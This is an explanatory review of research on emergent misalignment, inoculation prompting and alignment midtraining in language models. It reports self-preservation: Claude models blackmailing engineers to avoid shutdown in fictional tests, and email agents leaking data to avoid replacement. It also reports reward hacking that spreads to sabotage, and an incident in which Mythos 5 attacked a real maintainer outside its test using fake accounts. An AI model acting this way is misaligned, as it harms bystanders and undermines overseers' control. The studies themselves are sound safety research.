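After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The fine-tuned model suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to take, and that a user fed up with her husband consider a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% in GPT-4.1, a newer model, and lower in the weaker GPT-3.5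 and GPT-4o-mini.

### When the user asks for the insecure code

In a control experiment, the replies were the same, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. Since the replies were identical, the difference had to come from the requests, so the experiment isolates what a stated request adds to a set of examples. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intention matters as well as what it writes.

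The request kept the misalignment out of ordinary conversations, but in GPT-4.1 some of it remained and appeared when the conversation resembled the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) worded the test questions like the training requests. Each question followed the sentence "I'm preparing materials for my class" and came with a note about legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 models from the control experiment gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code gave almost none. In GPT-4o, the rate after the same control training was only 0.3%.

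### Several explanations for the same examples

The leading account starts from the fact that the same examples support several explanations. Suppose a learner considers three kinds of assistant and estimates how often each would give insecure code without a warning. The estimates are invented.

| Kind of assistant | After an ordinary request | After a request for insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5% | 90% |
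| Malicious | 90% | 90% |
| Helpful except when it writes code | 90% | 90% |

If the learner starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the assistant is malicious rather than helpful, each insecure reply to an ordinary request multiplies those odds by 18. Two replies raise them to about 3.3 to 1. If the users asked for insecure code, a helpful assistant is as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the odds stay at 1 to 99.

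The examples fit both of the last two rows, just as a house and a church fit both a rule about buildings and a rule about large things. The third kind of assistant would be enough to fit the training data, so it is unclear why the model goes further. The leading explanation is that the model already has representations of many characters from pretraining, including malicious ones, and that strengthening one of these is easier than learning an exception that applies only to code.

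Training doesn't literally calculate these odds, and the models did not adopt a single character. GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time. It was misaligned more often when it had to format its answers as Python strings, so it had partly linked misalignment to code.

Harmless examples can also produce emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it in GPT-4.1 by training the model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model perceives bad intentions even in these replies. A simpler possibility is that the training made the model more contrary in general, which also leads it to give harmful advice.

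### Evidence from inside the models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance, and each copy became broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in that activity, so researchers can add or subtract it like a function vector.

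The researchers picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and tested each one by adding it to the original model. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding one of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. This is better evidence than decoding, because changing the feature changed the behaviour. The word "persona" is still an interpretation, based largely on the texts that activate the feature.

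The same team also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wrong answers. It too became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. For the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers had produced the bad advice by telling GPT-4o to answer incorrectly, so details of the wording could have passed on the character that this instruction brought out to the fine-tuned copies. A reward is a number and can't carry such details. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

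*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These matches fit the idea that the character dates from pretraining, but they do not by themselves show that the models learned the features from those texts.

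*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment by eroding a model's safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had no safety training to lose. They also tested models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, and these did not become broadly misaligned. Erosion may still contribute, since Vetter and colleagues found that the narrow fine-tuning weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant.

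### Good behaviour until a cue appears

A small number of benign examples seem to reverse emergent misalignment, but ordinary test questions can miss misalignment that depends on a cue. Wang and colleagues report that 200 benign examples were enough to completely suppress emergent misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign conversations. The model seemed aligned on ordinary questions but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when it had to format them as Python strings.

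Mixing the two kinds of data hid far more of the misalignment. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were benign conversations, GPT-4o gave fewer than 0.4% misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% when it had to use the Python format. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% and 31.2%. The benign examples seem to have taught the models when to behave badly as well as how to behave well, so a general character is only part of the explanation.

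### Asking for the unwanted behaviour in training

The control experiment suggests a remedy. If a request for insecure code prevents most of the damage, developers could add a request for any unwanted behaviour in the training data, train the model on that data, and then remove the request. Two groups independently developed this idea in 2025 and called it inoculation prompting.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated inoculation by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an inoculation prompt, the model learned both habits. When the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" came before each training example, the model still learned to write in capitals, but it almost always answered in English once the prompt was removed. It used capitals somewhat less than the model trained without the prompt, so the technique also weakened the habit the researchers wanted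 to keep.

They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example in three data sets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code and the unpopular tastes. The prompt greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a similar one that only described the model as writing code for users did not, so changing the prompt between training and testing was not enough by itself.

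Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, got similar results in four other settings. In one, they trained a small Qwen model entirely on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the intended task. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before.

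### Why a request limits learning

An inoculation prompt makes the unwanted reply less surprising, which leaves less to learn from it. Let q be the probability of that kind of reply in the training data, p₀ the probability the model gives it before training with an ordinary prompt, and p₁ the probability it gives with the inoculation prompt. One measure of what remains to be learned is

log(q / p₁) = log(q / p₀) − log(p₁ / p₀)

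If q is 0.9, p₀ is 0.01 and p₁ is 0.6, the prompt reduces the gap from 4.50 to 0.41. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) formalizes this account for training on preferences and calls it "explaining away". The same mechanism made the weights change less in the networks of Russin and colleagues when the examples in the prompt already led to the right answer.

If this is right, prompts that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training should work better as inoculations. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90, depending on the setting, between how strongly a prompt brought out the behaviour and how well it worked. But a prompt containing an example of reward hacking worked well for the model Mixtral even though it had produced no hacking before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that inoculation prompts for emergent misalignment often failed to bring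 out the behaviour before training, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues with invented associations provides the best evidence that the meaning of the prompt matters. They taught a Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob." After that, "You are Bob." worked as an inoculation against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction. "You are Alice", which they had linked to capital letters, had a weaker effect.

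The model may also learn to show a behaviour only when the training prompt is present. Riché and Warncke's *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can stop a trait from spreading to conversations without that prompt. Varying the prompt's wording reduced this effect, so models kept more of the traits the researchers wanted but also showed more of the unwanted ones. Some of inoculation's apparent success therefore comes from the difference between the training and test prompts, but this does not explain every result, since Tan and colleagues' uninformative prompt failed.

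### Inoculation against reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model produces the bad behaviour itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) in which models that learned to hack the rewards on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Of the remedies tested, inoculation prompting prevented this spread most reliably.

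Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, such as by ending the program before the tests ran. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other situations, including one where they could frame a colleague for a legal violation. When the researchers wrote in the training prompt that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Training the model beforehand on documents with a similar message did not prevent the broader misalignment.

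The sentence changed what the model learned from cheating without stopping the cheating. Inoculation can also limit the cheating to the training prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute made another attempt, using other open models. The prompt that asked for hacking produced the highest average misalignment, but the rates were low and the error bars wide, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether inoculation works.

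### How the behaviour comes back

The main weakness of inoculation is that the behaviour often returns when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 benign examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. After ordinary training, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when asked for that format. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models, but adding the prompt back afterwards raised it to nearly 100%.

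Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often triggered the persona, though results varied widely between copies of the model. With another inoculation prompt, only very similar wording triggered it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special token to mark unsafe training data, and sentences that negated the token's meaning also often triggered bad behaviour. The models seem to respond more to a prompt's topic or form than to the instruction in it.

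*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In two sizes of Qwen model, prompts brought a behaviour back most strongly when they produced internal activity similar to that in training. Similarity in internal activity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did, but the evidence is correlational.

Training a model on its own replies helps in some cases. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers from another model's replies, it later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time when shown the inoculation prompt. When it learned from its own replies, it did so 11.6% of the time, and harmless or opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way.

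These failures matter in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). In the paper's tests on open models, users who typed the inoculation prompt got misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time, even though training had included clean examples to limit the problem.

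Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with an invented token. They trained the token to stand for the bad behaviour, used it as the inoculation prompt, and deleted it before deployment so that nobody could type it. The English prompt then produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment. An automated search with access to the weights also found prompts that restored much of the bad behaviour in one model and some of it in another. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

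Inoculation also has more ordinary known problems. Wichers and colleagues told models to treat the user's solution as correct, and found that the inoculation was much less effective when the instruction began with "Respond" instead of "Behave". Two of their six models became more willing to misbehave on request. The method also requires developers to know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent.

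### What people might do

None of the brain studies considered here predicted emergent misalignment. They tested people and animals on a learned rule or closely related tasks, so they could not have detected a change in conduct in other situations. They also do not show how readily people infer someone's general character from a few narrow examples.

Inoculation has a closer human parallel. When Li, Delgado and Phelps told people the true odds of a reward, their brains responded less to feedback, much as an inoculation prompt leaves a model less to learn from each example. But an inoculation prompt is useful only if its effect lasts after the prompt is removed. An experimenter could test for a lasting effect in people by asking one group to give wrong answers in a quiz, rewarding another group for wrong answers without asking for them, and then comparing how honest the two groups are in an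 unrelated task.

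## Teaching a model its values by documents and by demonstrations

Several kinds of assistant could have written a set of insecure code examples, and a model trained on them can come to act like a malicious one (emergent misalignment). Examples of good behaviour are ambiguous in the same way. An assistant that declines to help with a fraud may be honest, or it may just avoid questions about money. A developer can try to remove the ambiguity by also training the model on text that explains what the examples are meant to teach. Some companies already have a suitable text, or spec, that describes how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

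### One set of cheeses, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) started with chats in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or only for certain cheeses. They wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to pro-American values. They generated a varied collection of documents about each spec, midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each collection, and then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

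The first copy went on to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since both copies had the same fine-tuning, the difference must have come from the documents.

The documents stated a general value, so a model that applied it to fashion was only doing what they described. The chats about cheese contain no information about fashion, so it is more surprising that they helped. Copies trained on the documents without the chats generalized less well. The chats may have taught the model to act on the values in the documents, much as practice with some functions helped Cook and colleagues' models execute others whose code they had only read.

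### An email agent facing replacement

Li and colleagues then tried the method on more serious behaviour. In their tests, a model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being replaced can distort judgment and why a model that knows little about its situation should not reason that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

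The demonstrations were single replies in ordinary conversations, so they were very different from the tests. This is how often the models took a misaligned action:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither documents nor demonstrations alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. This is clearly true of Qwen2.5, but in Qwen3, demonstrations with reasoning had already removed most of the misaligned actions, and the combination halved the rest. In both models, documents followed by demonstrations without reasoning did better than demonstrations with reasoning alone. That could be useful to developers who monitor a model's written reasoning and would rather not train on it directly.

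The researchers also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations did not include reasoning, and 10 times fewer when they did. With the largest numbers of demonstrations, Qwen3 did as well without the documents as with them if the demonstrations included reasoning. Both methods then brought misaligned actions close to zero, so the test was too easy to reveal any remaining difference. Each point came from a single training run.

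The method reduces only the number of demonstrations needed. The documents contained 41 million tokens, so even the largest set of 80,000 demonstrations contained less text unless the demonstrations averaged more than about 510 tokens each. The method is therefore most useful when good demonstrations are hard to produce or cannot cover the situations that matter.

### Rules with and without reasons

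Developers disagree about whether a spec should rely on detailed rules or on explanations. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules. The last two were the same length, and the researchers used the same amount of training text for all three.

Explanations and subrules both reduced misaligned actions. They differed more in their effect on policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. For example, a model might treat a rule against tampering with AI systems as a reason to stop the company from replacing it. In Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

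A model can use an explanation to decide cases that a rule's wording leaves open, while a subrule covers only the cases its writer thought of. This would explain the result, but the demonstrations may also have differed between the specs, and part of the benefit could have come from that difference. Detailed rules helped too, so the experiment gives no reason to leave them out.

### Demonstrations that include the reasons

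Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. They think that in unfamiliar settings the models relied on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

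The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on demonstrations from situations much like the tests, in which the assistant always declined to take the harmful action. They then changed the demonstrations so that the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons. Finally, they replaced these demonstrations with conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The table shows average rates of misaligned action on tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

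| Training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| No added data | 22% |
| Similar situations, harmful action declined, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with reasons, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Similar situations, with reasons, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data used 28 times fewer tokens than the largest set and achieved the same result, even though it never put the assistant itself in a dilemma. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Training directly on situations like the tests risks removing the symptom the tests measure while leaving the problem in place elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from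 the tests.

The 28-fold saving leaves out the work of making the data. To produce each piece of advice, Claude drafted a reply and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Without this rewrite, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. So the demonstrations carried much of the constitution's content, although the training text didn't include the constitution itself, and teaching by documents and teaching by demonstrations are not fully separate methods.

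Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The first two kinds of demonstration support this, because the assistant behaved well in both. But the instructions that brought out the reasons, and the later rewriting, could also have made the replies more careful or more consistent. A stricter test would delete only the sentences that give reasons and leave the rest of the replies unchanged.

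One variation reverses inoculation prompting by placing an instruction to "stop at nothing" before replies in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misalignment further. A good reply is more surprising after a ruthless instruction, so the model has more to learn from it, whereas an inoculation prompt reduces what the model can learn from a bad reply.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and the later fine-tuning used only general chats. Adding about 12,000 stories that narrated a character's thoughts and feelings reduced misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the other documents alone. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement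 learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

Models that recalled the constitution better also behaved better in the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had absorbed the constitution and were not just reciting it. The evidence is weak, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and conduct independently. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

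### Gemini and the difficulty of midtraining

In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a similar experiment with Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a short description of desirable traits and generated documents, such as blog posts, emails and forum threads, set in a world where Gemini has those traits. They midtrained the model on the documents and then fine-tuned it on chats in which the assistant showed the traits.

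The four tests differed from the training chats. In the first, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm a delusion. In the second, it could break rules to meet a performance target. The third was a version of the email test. In the fourth, another model spent five turns trying to make it act against a trait. Fine-tuning on chats improved results on all four tests. Midtraining improved results on most of them and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning.

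Early models midtrained on the documents could recall more of the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team spent many weeks without a good result from midtraining, which often damaged the model's other abilities. This damage can look like an improvement in safety, because a model that loses the ability to use tools also can't misuse them.

Demonstrations also caused a problem. To teach "appropriate agency", the researchers wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned from them to ask for clarification of everything, even "What is 1+1?" Demonstrations have to include cases where a behaviour would be wrong, or the model may learn to always do it.

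### OpenAI's contrary result

Some earlier work had reported large benefits from documents about AI behaviour in general. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added documents in which AIs behaved well or badly, at about 1% of the training text. On multiple-choice questions about what an AI should do in a difficult situation, the model trained without these documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The model given documents about good behaviour chose it 9% of the time, and the one given documents about bad behaviour 51%.

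The researchers had generated thousands of documents for each of these questions, so the test was close to the training. But on questions without matching documents, the good examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. After both models went through the same fine-tuning and preference training, which included safety examples, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. In this last comparison, the prompt also asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

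OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes testing the same documents on a model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, around 340 million tokens. A second trained on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, without any safety training.

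The three copies ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The copies also took seven chat tests that were more realistic, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations. The copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples scored about the same on five of these, and the copy trained on bad examples did better on a sixth, which measured concern for people's long-term well-being. The average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly when the model had to act on its own, in tests of secret rule-breaking and of cheating on impossible coding tasks.

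The result is strong evidence against the idea that stories about good AIs reliably make a model good. It also raises a problem for the more favourable studies, because in the chat tests both kinds of document gave scores at least as high as no documents. Tice and colleagues had seen something similar. After fine-tuning, the model they had trained on bad examples was less misaligned than the ordinary one. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may draw a model's attention to the subject of misbehaviour, which may help it learn good behaviour in later training.

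If so, comparing documents with no documents can lead to the wrong conclusion about what caused the effect. The cheese experiment avoids this problem because it compared two specs. A suitable control for the email tests would be documents that discuss AI self-preservation just as often but defend it, followed by the same demonstrations.

### Content, model, later training or evaluation?

The studies differ in several ways at once:

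| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A spec and its reasons | Demonstrations of the spec | Far fewer misaligned actions in the email tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | A constitution and stories | General chats | Blackmail down from 65% to 19% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's intended traits | Demonstrations of the traits | Improvement on most of four tests |
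| Tice and colleagues | Stories about AIs | General and safety training | Large effect on multiple-choice questions |
| OpenAI | The same kind of stories | Reasoning training, no safety training | Little effect beyond multiple-choice questions |

The content of the documents can't explain why OpenAI found a smaller effect than Tice and colleagues, because both used documents from the same collection. Content may help explain the contrast with the first three studies, whose documents described the values of the model in training. But Anthropic also reduced misalignment with fiction about other AIs. The amount of text is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic used only 14 million tokens of this fiction and Li and colleagues needed only 41 million tokens.

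Model size doesn't explain much either, since Claude and Gemini models benefited. OpenAI's model did choose the aligned option more often than the small models from the start, so it had less room to improve on those questions.

The tests explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues measured success with the email tests, and Kutasov and colleagues relied heavily on blackmail and related scenarios. OpenAI's chat tests included a blackmail scenario, in which the copy with good examples behaved better than the copy with bad ones. On the kind of test the favourable studies used most, OpenAI's result therefore agreed with theirs. OpenAI's conclusion is more negative because it used a broader set of tests.

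Later training looks like the most important difference. Li and colleagues found that documents did much less without demonstrations, and OpenAI's model received no demonstrations of good conduct after its documents. Anthropic's 19% is an exception, because the fine-tuning in that experiment consisted of general chats. But OpenAI's model, unlike Anthropic's, had been through a long course of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which could have weakened the documents' effect. OpenAI could test whether demonstrations matter by giving its three copies the same demonstrations of good conduct. If the copy with good examples then behaved better than the other two, the documents had an effect that appeared only with demonstrations.

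### When a few demonstrations disagree with the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, kept the documents the same and changed the later training. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents described dispatchers who followed a charter of fairness rules that ignored cost, and another described dispatchers who chose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice.

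After training on the charter documents, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time when the two motives conflicted. The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the cheapest crew got the job even though the charter called for a different crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite 190 million tokens of documents. Its answers to questions hardly changed, and still showed knowledge of the charter and a stated preference for following rules over making a profit.

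Only the 2% of assignments in which the motives conflicted gave any information about which motive was right. Suppose the documents give a learner odds of a million to one in favour of the charter, and each conflicting assignment is ten times as likely if profit is the real motive. Seven such assignments are enough to make the odds ten to one in favour of profit, and the model saw 164. In every one, the answer treated as right was the cheaper one, so the model arguably learned what the demonstrations taught. A small number of bad demonstrations can therefore do a lot of damage if they are the only ones that bear on a conflict between motives.

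Baines and colleagues tried demonstrations in which 10% of the assignments favoured the charter, 10% favoured the cheapest crew and the rest fitted both motives. These demonstrations also made models trained on either set of documents follow their original motive less strongly.

The researchers also tested whether documents can teach rules that no demonstration covers. The charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning demonstrations covered five. For the other two, the charter documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain was smaller when the documents contained general descriptions instead of worked examples of the two clauses.

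The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training method. In another Gemma model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the next stage was ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew.

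These experiments use a simple invented task and mostly one training run per condition, but they make later training a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's result. They also show that a model's behavior can reverse while its stated values stay the same.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

A similar gap appeared in July 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was taking a cybersecurity test. The model submitted malicious code to a software project outside the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, reports that no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026).

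Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information that indicated the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Starting from the same summary, they either let the model continue its task or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

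With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was outside the limits. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models.

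The answers and the attacks came from separate runs, so a model that attacked did not have an earlier answer calling the attack harmful in its context. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many cases, the question may have prompted reasoning about harm that would not otherwise have occurred. A researcher could test this by asking the question mid-task and then letting the model continue with its answer still in context.

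An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect than the facts did. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Those three runs resemble goal neglect, but goal neglect was not the model's main failure, because it usually obeyed the explicit instruction.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without details of the training. Their suggestion fits Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail by Claude 4, whose safety training had consisted mostly of chats. It also fits the finding that a few demonstrations can reverse a model's choices without changing its answers about the charter. A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in the replays, but it also reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment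 test, so its restraint there may not show how it would act elsewhere.
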